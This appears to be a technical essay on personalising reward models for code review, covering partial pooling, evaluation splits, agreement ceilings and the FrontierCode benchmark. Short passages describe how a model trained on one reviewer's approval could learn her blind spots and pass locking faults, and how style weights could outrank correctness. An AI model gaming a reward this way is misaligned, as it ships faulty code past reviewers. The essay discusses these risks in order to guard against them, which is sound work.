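Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users whose preferences researchers designed to differ. In PReF's tests, a language model played the users, each with two assigned traits, such as a preference for short answers. After 20 answers from a user, judges simulating people preferred PReF's output to the unadapted model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers and learned their preferences from 15 comparisons each. The volunteers chose the personalised answer over GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 77%).

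Larger collections of real preferences have been less encouraging. PRISM contains feedback on chatbot answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two papers tested several methods on it by predicting which answer a person would choose:

| Method | Accuracy in Bose and colleagues (2025) | Accuracy in Lee and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 59.2% |
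| PAL, which places each person at a point in a space of preferences | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method, VRF | – | 61.8% |

The papers used different base models, so only comparisons within a column are fair. LoRe's large lead in the first column disappears in the second, and Eldagla and colleagues found a likely reason in November 2026. LoRe's released code formatted chosen answers as plain text but rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model's. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy in the published results to this bug.

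Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a population part and an individual part, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and measured what each contributed. On Community Alignment, another large dataset of chatbot preferences, the population part improved accuracy by 3 percentage points over the pretrained reward model. The individual part changed accuracy by −0.07 points, indistinguishable from zero, and it didn't help even for people with at least 200 comparisons. For new users with five comparisons, predictions from adapted weights were 1.2 points worse than predictions from the population's weights.

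When the researchers planted two opposing groups in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, which shows that the method could find individual preferences when they existed. So either the real users' differences were weak, or the model's features didn't capture them.

Code conventions may be closer to the planted groups than to PRISM. P's and Q's preferences are strong, opposite and visible in the code, whereas a person's taste in chatbot answers may vary with the topic and the day. This is a reason to expect project weights to help more than reviewer weights, but nobody has yet compared the two. Papers on newer methods don't make this comparison either. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested adaptation to new users on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) used constructed and simulated preferences.

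### How far to trust local data

The penalty in the fitting formula is a form of partial pooling. The simplest case shows how strong the penalty should be. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one number for each project, such as how much its reviewers like exceptions. Projects' true values vary around the overall average with variance $\tau^2$, and comments on a project vary around its true value with noise variance $\sigma^2$.

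The average of $n$ comments from one project has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Using the overall average as the estimate for that project has an error variance of $\tau^2$. The best combination weights each in proportion to one divided by its variance, so the weight on local data is

$$\frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The constant $k$ is the number of comments at which local and shared evidence count equally. With $k = 25$, local evidence gets 17% of the weight at five comments, 50% at 25, 80% at 100 and 95% at 500.

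Suppose a project has 500 comments from 25 reviewers, 20 each. At $k = 25$, the project's own data get 95% of the weight, but each reviewer's own data get only 44%. If one comment in ten concerns error handling, the project has 50 comments on that subject and a weight of 67%, while each reviewer has two and a weight of 7%. In the five large projects that Hajari and colleagues measured, the median reviewer did only two to four reviews a month, so waiting for more data would take years. Reviewers in one project probably also differ less from each other than projects do, because they share its conventions. That makes $\tau^2$ smaller and $k$ larger, which lowers the reviewer's weight further.

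The formula treats a project's comments as independent, which flatters projects with few reviewers. If individual tastes within a project vary with variance $\rho^2$, and $m$ reviewers each wrote an equal number of its $n$ comments, the weight becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \rho^2/m + \sigma^2/n}$$

If $\tau^2$ and $\rho^2$ are both 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 25, 500 comments from ten reviewers get 87% of the weight, while 500 from one reviewer get 49%. With only one reviewer, the weight stays below 50% however many comments there are, because more comments from the same person don't help distinguish the project's preferences from the reviewer's own.

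The right $k$ also depends on the question. Suppose 80% of projects use exceptions, 20% use error values, and reviewers follow their project's convention 90% of the time. If a preference for exceptions counts as +1 and a preference for error values as −1, the noise variance is 0.36 and the variance between projects is 0.41, so $k$ is about 0.9 and five comments from a project get 85% of the weight. For null checks, on which projects hardly differ, $k$ could be in the hundreds. With $k = 25$ for everything, the model would need more than 12 unanimous comments from Q before it stopped recommending exceptions there, and a few careless approvals would affect its estimate for null checks more than they should. Estimating $k$ separately for each kind of comment avoids both problems.

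VRF applies a similar idea to individual comparisons, giving more weight to those that reveal a person's preferences clearly. Its estimate of those preferences becomes more certain as comparisons accumulate. On PRISM, its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from a new user.

### What specialised training has done for code

Giagnorio and colleagues give the best evidence on how specific training data for code should be. They hid parts of lines added by 136 developers who contribute to Apache and Spring, two organisations with many open-source Java projects, and models had to fill in the missing code exactly. They fine-tuned one set of models on each developer's own earlier code and another on earlier code from the whole organisation, then tested both on the developer's 500 most recent examples.

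Training a small model on the organisation's code raised its exact-match rate by an average of 7.8 percentage points at Apache and 2.8 at Spring. The improvement was statistically significant for 64% of the developers, compared with 30% when the model was trained on their own code. Models trained on the organisation's code outperformed those trained on the developer's own code in 89% of cases at Apache and 81% at Spring.

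The organisation's datasets were far larger, though, often with hundreds of thousands of examples against a few thousand. For 20 developers, the researchers cut the organisation's data to the size of the developer's own. Only five differences were then significant, and all five favoured the developer's own code. As partial pooling predicts, a judgment from the person being modelled is more informative than one from a colleague, but colleagues supply so many more judgments that their combined data is usually more useful.

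Part of the gain came from learning the codebase rather than anyone's style. The developers who benefited most had written a lot of repetitive, project-specific code that a general model couldn't predict. Exact matching also doesn't measure whether a reviewer would have accepted a different completion.

*MPCODER* (2024) focuses more directly on style. It generates code for a given user ID, using explicit style features and a learned representation of subtler habits. It trains this representation by contrasting users with one another. Such a model can imitate how Ana writes code, but she may ask for different things in other people's code, and only her reviews would show that.

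For reviews themselves, the closest evidence comes from Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*. They combined C# code reviews from five repositories at Lovion, a German software company, with public C# code reviews. They used the mixture to fine-tune two general models and CodeReviewer, which had already been trained on reviews in several programming languages.

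The fine-tuned CodeReviewer was better than the original at predicting whether a change needed a comment, but worse at revising code. Its comments overlapped more with human comments (a score of 9.08, up from 5.32), but six engineers rated them slightly less informative and relevant than the original model's. Begolli and colleagues suggest that the overlap rose partly because the model had learned to use emojis, which were frequent in the training data. Code Llama, a general model, also improved in the engineers' ratings.

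The gains don't prove that training on a company's own reviews helps, because the fine-tuned models saw more C# as well as Lovion's code. Lovion supplied only 18% of the training examples for writing comments and 13% of those for revising code. The study has no model trained on Lovion's reviews alone and none trained on the public C# reviews alone. To separate the two effects, a developer could train one model on public C# reviews and another on an equal number of reviews that included Lovion's, then test both on later changes at Lovion.

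The study isolates the effect of human language fairly well. Lovion's reviewers wrote in German, and the public comments were in English. When CodeReviewer was trained on the mixture, the engineers' two average ratings of its comments were below 1.5 out of 5. After the researchers machine-translated the German comments and retrained the model, both ratings rose above 3.

Giagnorio and colleagues separated the effect of the organisation's code from that of extra training in the programming language. They trained additional models on the same amount of Java code from outside Apache and Spring. The organisation's code gave significantly better results for 12 of 20 developers, and the outside code did not give significantly better results for any. Training on an organisation's code can therefore help more than training on other code in the same language, at least for code completion.

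### Writing for a particular reviewer

If Ana will review a change to P, an agent that adds a helper function saves her a comment and the author a revision. Suppose Ana and Ben each review half of the changes to P that add null checks, and each always objects to the other's style. An agent that always uses the same style needs an extra round of review for half of these changes. Knowing the reviewer would let it avoid those extra rounds, and guessing the reviewer with 70% accuracy would reduce them to 30% of the changes.

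That last case is common, because many projects assign a reviewer only after the author has opened the pull request, and someone else may join later. The savings also come only from questions where reviewers disagree, since a project-level reward does just as well when they agree.

The larger problem comes after the merge. Half of P's null checks would have helper functions and half wouldn't, depending on which reviewer was free that week. Maintainers would have to read both styles, and later agents would copy whichever was nearby. Ana's preference would also stay in the code after she left, with no one there to defend it.

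Personalising a reward model to one reviewer could also weaken the review. A model rewarded for Ana's approval can learn what she overlooks as well as what she likes. If Ana rarely checks how code handles locks, changes with locking faults will still earn her approval, and training will not discourage them. A reward based on several reviewers is harder to earn with faulty code because they are less likely to share a blind spot.

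A safer use for reviewer weights is to adapt how an agent presents a pull request. Ana may want a long explanation with each pull request and Ben a short one, and the agent can adapt to both without changing the code. It could also show Ana the riskiest files first. These choices affect only one reviewer and don't last beyond the review.

### A project reward that keeps the disagreement

Reviewers' identities are still useful in training, even if the agent never writes for a particular reviewer. To build a project-level reward, the developer can estimate each reviewer's preferences with partial pooling and then check how much they vary. In P, Ana and Ben both score the exception 2 points above the error value, so the average difference is 2 points and they agree. Ana prefers the helper function by 1 point and Ben prefers the code left in place by 1 point, so the average difference is zero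 but their preferences are 2 points apart. The developer can reward using the exception and leave the choice about the helper function out of the reward.

Predicted score ranges also become more useful when the reward model takes the project as an input. Differences between projects no longer widen the ranges, so a wide range usually means that the project's own reviewers disagree with each other or are inconsistent.

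This approach saves fewer revisions than personalising to a reviewer on questions that divide reviewers, but P's code doesn't depend on who reviews it, and the model doesn't need a profile of each new reviewer. It also identifies questions that P's maintainers might want to settle with a written rule.

All of this depends on the estimated split being accurate, and VRF's results on PRISM are somewhat encouraging. VRF raised accuracy by less than 2 points over a pooled reward, but it cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual choices by 68%. A model may therefore estimate the uncertainty of a choice better even if it isn't much better at predicting the choice itself.

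### Small projects, private reviews and new rules

A project with ten comments will rely on data from other projects, so the choice of those projects matters. For firmware whose compiler doesn't support exceptions, the average of projects with the same language, framework or hardware is a better starting point than the average of all projects. *P-GenRM* (2026) similarly groups chatbot users' past preferences into clusters and uses these as prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback. Eldagla and colleagues found that adapting from five comparisons made predictions worse, so a developer should keep the shared weights until the local ones do better on comparisons not used for fitting.

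The smaller options are better for privacy. A company can download fixed features, fit a few weights on its own machines and never send its reviews elsewhere. An adapter trained on private code may reproduce pieces of it, so the company has to guard the adapter as carefully as the code. Reviewer vectors describe individual people, so a manager could use them to see who is strict, and reviewers who know this may comment differently. Deleting a departed reviewer's vector is easy, but that person's judgments also shaped the shared features, and removing that influence requires retraining.

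Old comments become misleading when a convention changes. Suppose P has 500 comments in favour of exceptions, switches to error values and receives 20 new comments a month. If all comments count equally, the local average favours exceptions for another 25 months. If the developer uses only the most recent 120 comments, the average favours error values after three months. The shorter history makes the average somewhat less precise, and at $k = 25$ the weight on local data falls from 95% to 83%. When P's maintainers announce the change, the developer can discard the older comments on that subject immediately.

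### Keeping local preferences away from correctness and security

Adaptation can also teach a model a project's bad habits. If Q's reviewers are busy and approve several changes without null checks, fitting will adjust the weights as if this were a preference. A high $k$ for faults slows this down, but enough careless approvals will overcome it.

LoRe's requirement that weights add up to 1 creates a further problem, because putting more weight on a project's style preferences leaves less for everything else. Say one feature drops by 3 when a null check is missing, and another rises by 2 when the code follows local style. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the missing check lowers the reward by 2.25 and following local style raises it by 0.5. With weights of 0.35 and 0.65, the missing check lowers it by 1.05 and the style raises it by 1.3, so faulty code in the right style gets a higher reward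 than a correct fix in the wrong one.

A developer can prevent this by fitting the quality part once, on everyone's data, and limiting how much the local part can add or subtract:

$$r(\text{change}, \text{project}) = \text{quality}(\text{change}) + \max\!\left(-c,\ \min\!\left(c,\ \text{local}(\text{project}, \text{change})\right)\right)$$

In the running example, the null check is worth 3 points. With $c = 1$, the local rewards of two versions can differ by at most 2 points, however many conventions are involved, so the version with the check always wins. Without the limit, four conventions that each add or subtract a point could create a difference of 8 points, more than the check is worth. For faults that tests or security scanners can detect, a stricter approach is to reject the faulty versions first and use the local reward only to choose among the rest.

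Some projects have good reasons for a different standard. One developer in the CodeRabbit study declined error handling because the code was a prototype, while software for a medical device may need checks that would be excessive in most projects. The local part can safely learn a stricter standard than the shared one, but it should apply a looser one only with a maintainer's written permission, because past approvals don't show whether a reviewer made a deliberate exception or missed the problem.

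## Testing a model when reviewers apply different standards

The developer's choice of which judgments to set aside for testing affects how well a pooled, rule-guided or adapted system appears to work. In the earlier example, Ana wrote most of P's review comments, so a test on a random sample of them would mainly measure how well a model predicts her judgments.

### What each data split tests

Researchers who study disagreement about text face a similar choice. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) uses two splits. In its instance split, the test texts are new, but the model may have seen other judgments by the same people. In its annotator split, the people are new, but the model may have seen the same texts. Code review adds projects and dates:

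| Set aside for testing | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Random judgments | The model can fill gaps in a record it has mostly seen |
| Later changes in known projects | It can handle new code under a project's current rules |
| All judgments by some reviewers in known projects | It has learned preferences that a project's reviewers share |
| Whole projects | It can work out the conventions of a project it has never seen |

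The developer can train on changes from before a certain date and test on later ones. Networking dropped its comment rule in August 2024, so a split at that date would show whether a model still enforces the old rule. A random split would mix old and new reviews in both the training and test sets.

All the judgments on one pull request should stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the model may be tested on a change after training on another reviewer's comment about it. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicts people's verdicts on social situations described in online posts. It compares a random split with one that keeps each situation on one side, and notes that keeping situations together was the hardest setting in earlier work.

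To test a model on an unseen reviewer such as Ben, the developer removes all of his judgments from training, along with other people's judgments of the changes in his test set. An adapted system may need a few of Ben's judgments to fit his weights, so the developer can give it his first 20 judgments and test it on later ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes models that process every input the same way and then use a separate predictor for each annotator. Such a model can't make a personal prediction for Ben until someone trains a predictor on some of his judgments.

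When testing on unseen projects, setting aside whole organisations is safer than setting aside single repositories, because repositories with the same maintainers probably share conventions. Each system should get the information it would have in practice, such as the project's code, its guidance file and a fixed number of past reviews.

### How a random split rewards recognising a reviewer

Geva and colleagues found that models could often recognise prolific crowd workers from their questions. They also measured how much a random split can overstate a model's accuracy. In a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions from small groups of workers absent from training than on random splits of the same size. In the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in only about half the cases.

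Geva and colleagues tested whether a new writer's questions were simply harder. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10–30% of the writer's test questions into the training set, keeping that set the same size. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. In two of the three datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mainly lacked examples from that writer. A developer can run the same test by moving some of Ana's comments into the training set.

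Unlike the crowd workers, who wrote the text that the model read, a code reviewer usually hasn't written the diff. But a model can still predict who the reviewer is. If Ana reviews nearly everything in P's billing folder, the model can do this from the file path alone.

**Results by project and reviewer.** A developer should publish results for each project and each reviewer next to the overall score. In the earlier example, where 80% of tasks were in P, a system that always used exceptions was right on every task in P and none in Q. Its overall score was 80%, but it would be 50% if the two projects had equal weight.

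Results for individual reviewers need error bars, because many reviewers will have few judgments. Suppose 50 reviewers each supply 20 test judgments, and a model is right 80% of the time for each reviewer. The lowest of the 50 scores will typically be about 60% by chance alone. A developer who sees that score should collect more judgments from that reviewer before concluding that the model works poorly for them.

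### The agreement ceiling

Even a perfect model of a project's standards won't match every reviewer. Suppose each reviewer independently matches the project's consensus on 85% of yes-or-no decisions. Two reviewers agree if both match the consensus or both depart from it:

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

Two reviewers agree with each other 74.5% of the time, and each agrees with the consensus 85% of the time. A model that always matches the consensus therefore agrees with either reviewer more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no specific information about them. The agreement rate between reviewers is therefore not an upper limit for the model. If the goal is to learn the project's standard, the limit is 85%.

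A score above 85% may mean that the model has learned an individual. Suppose Ana supplies 60% of the test judgments, eight colleagues supply 5% each, and Ana departs from the consensus in ways that a model can predict:

| Model | Score against Ana | Score against each colleague | Average over judgments | Average over reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the consensus | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
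| Always decides as Ana would | 100% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 77.3% |
| Decides as Ana would on her changes, matches the consensus elsewhere | 100% | 85% | 94% | 86.7% |

The usual average over judgments ranks the model of P's consensus last. Giving each reviewer equal weight moves it above the model that always imitates Ana, but still leaves it below the model that imitates her only on her own changes. The developer can detect this second imitator by asking Ben to judge a sample of Ana's changes. It will agree with him only 74.5% of the time, against 85% for the consensus model.

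Learning Ana's standards is the right result if the product is meant to predict her next comment, but the wrong one for an agent that writes code for P.

Having more reviewers per change raises the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three reviewers matches the consensus 94% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 97% of the time. The developer should also report the score of a model that approves everything. If the consensus is to approve 80% of changes, that model agrees with a single reviewer 71% of the time, so the useful range of scores against a single reviewer is only 71% to 85%.

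In practice, nobody knows the 85% in advance. If two reviewers agree at rate $a$, and each matches the consensus equally often and more than half the time, the matching rate is

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

This formula gives too high a ceiling when some changes are harder to judge than others. Suppose every reviewer matches the consensus on 62.5% of changes, and each matches it 60% of the time on the rest. The true matching rate is still 85%, but two reviewers now agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives 90%. Visible votes also raise the estimated ceiling, because a reviewer who follows a colleague's vote increases the agreement rate without becoming more accurate. METR's 68% baseline can't be used as the agreement rate because its maintainers never judged the same patches.

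### FrontierCode's maintainer-written standards

Someone testing a model can ask a person from each project to write down what the project would accept, instead of looking for a consensus in past reviews. The coding company Cognition did this for FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

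Some of the criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Blockers can concern performance or the scope of the change as well as whether the code works. Other criteria, such as readability, have weights. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The model's instructions include the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style, as an AGENTS.md file might, but the model has to infer other preferences from the code.

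Lu and colleagues describe several checks on the criteria. The task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a good score with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Four more solutions, meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, test whether the scale separates good work from mediocre work. An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review the task, and either can send it back.

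These checks should remove many careless mistakes and loopholes. They are less suited to detecting a maintainer's personal taste, because the person who wrote the criteria also decides which alternative solutions are valid. Lu and colleagues also report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes, but this definition doesn't specify whose judgment counts when maintainers disagree about what is wrong.

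**The LOG_WARNING blocker.** One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The model has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error (a program's usual channel for error messages), and use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings have several lines. In simplified form, the choice is:

```cpp
// Passes the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
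              << "Only use it with older tools.\n";

// Fails the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Only use it with older tools.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` also writes to standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the version that fails.

The blocker has a sound design reason. The task asked for a function that would handle all warnings, but the failing version bypasses it for every line after the first. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest to the screen.

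But the blocker could reflect one maintainer's taste. According to the task, warnings always go to standard error, so nobody is planning the change that would cause trouble. The instructions don't cover multi-line warnings. Another maintainer might merge the patch with a comment, or not mind at all.

The design argument justifies asking for a revision. It is less clear that the patch deserves zero, the same score as code that doesn't compile. A maintainer gives it that score by making the criterion a blocker instead of assigning it a weight. Other jsonschema maintainers could settle the matter by judging both versions independently.

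Small disagreements about blockers can affect many tasks. Suppose each task has ten blockers, and there is a 5% chance that a second maintainer would drop any given one. Then 40% of tasks would contain at least one disputed blocker. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports 43% more blockers in the October version. The same increase in this example would raise the share to 52%.

Like the original, the October version seems to have no published figure for agreement between maintainers. Without one, nobody can calculate the benchmark's ceiling or tell how much of a model's shortfall comes from preferences that the rest of the project doesn't share.

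Version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories, and its tasks usually require larger changes. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the original version. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the merged code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the project's maintainers. Fixing such problems makes the benchmark a better test of correctness. It also means the benchmark's standard often differs from what the project accepted at the time, though the merged change wouldn't necessarily fail.

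The October scores are for each model's best reasoning effort. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the scores for Fable and Carbon from Anthropic's comparison in November:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
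| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

A solution scores zero unless it passes every blocker, and the maximum score is 100%. Fable must therefore have passed every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, for the previous version, that the pass rate is separate from the score. Neither the score nor the pass rate shows whether a failed attempt contained a bug or only broke a maintainer's design rule.

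### Correctness, rules and acceptance

Separate scores would show that distinction. He and colleagues already measured compliance with norms separately from functional tests when they evaluated RepoNorm. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) defines a rule more narrowly for its benchmark, SWE-CC. A rule is included only if it comes from a project's contribution documents, is mandatory, governs the agent's own actions, and leaves something a checker can open and inspect.

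This definition depends little on a grader's preferences. A requirement to add a changelog entry could qualify, but the preference about multi-line warnings couldn't unless the jsonschema project had written it down. SWE-CC therefore can't measure whether a model follows unwritten conventions, which only the project's reviewers can judge.

Acceptance needs its own score because maintainers refuse changes for reasons unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had closed as "slop", or low-quality AI output. Some maintainers pointed to incorrect fixes or failed builds. Others cited a project's AI policy, objected to AI-generated code on principle or said only that the change looked AI-generated. Most gave no comment. A model trained or tested on these refusals alone would treat a correct patch that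 breaks an AI policy like one that doesn't work.

### An experiment to compare the approaches

To compare pooled, rule-guided and adapted systems directly, researchers would need to start all of them from the same model and the same past reviews. They could, for example, use 40 projects with five active maintainers each, training on 20 and setting the other 20 aside. In each training project, they would also leave out everything two of the five maintainers had written, including any guidance, so that the experiment covers unseen reviewers as well as unseen projects. All the tasks would be new.

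Four systems would attempt ten tasks in each project:

| System | Information about the project beyond its code |
|---|---|
| Pooled | None |
| Rule-guided | A guidance file |
| Adapted | Project weights fitted to past reviews |
| Combined | Both |

For the projects set aside, the researchers would use the same 50 past reviews to fit the weights and to write the guidance file. Otherwise, one system might do better only because it had more information.

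The researchers should measure correctness first, with hidden tests and a separate check for security faults. The tests must accept every valid solution. For example, a test that expects an exception would count Q's error values as a bug. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the tests to each solution's details, and the same method could work here.

All five maintainers would then judge every change without seeing each other's votes or knowing which system wrote it. For each objection, they would say whether it concerns a fault, a written rule, an unwritten convention or their own preference, and whether it would block a merge. A month later, they would judge a tenth of the changes again. Differences between a maintainer's two answers would give an estimate of noise, and any disagreement beyond that noise between maintainers of the same project would be mostly taste.

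The main result would be each system's acceptance rate on the tasks that all four systems solved correctly. If the researchers instead measured acceptance on all of each system's correct solutions, a system that solved only easy tasks could look better than one that also solved hard ones.

If each maintainer reviewed 40 changes plus four repeats, at 15 minutes each, the reviewing would take about 2,200 hours. That is a lot, but the FrontierCode maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on the original 150 tasks. Requiring five maintainers also excludes small projects, where it is hardest to tell one person's taste from the project's conventions.

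Forty projects would be enough to detect only fairly large differences. If the benefit of guidance varies between projects with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average benefit extends about 6 points either way, or about 9 points for the 20 unseen projects alone. Adding tasks to the same projects would help less than adding projects, because more tasks don't reduce the real variation between projects.

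The researchers could also give each rule-guided system another project's guidance file and score the results automatically. If the system follows the guidance, it should report errors differently between P and Q while its solutions remain correct. If correctness drops as well, the guidance is affecting more than conventions.

If the adapted system beat the pooled one with the three familiar maintainers but not with the two unseen ones, it would have learned individual taste. If it also beat the pooled one with the unseen maintainers, it would have learned something the project shares. If the rule-guided system did as well as the adapted one on the held-out projects, a developer would have good reason to prefer the rules, since maintainers can read and correct them.
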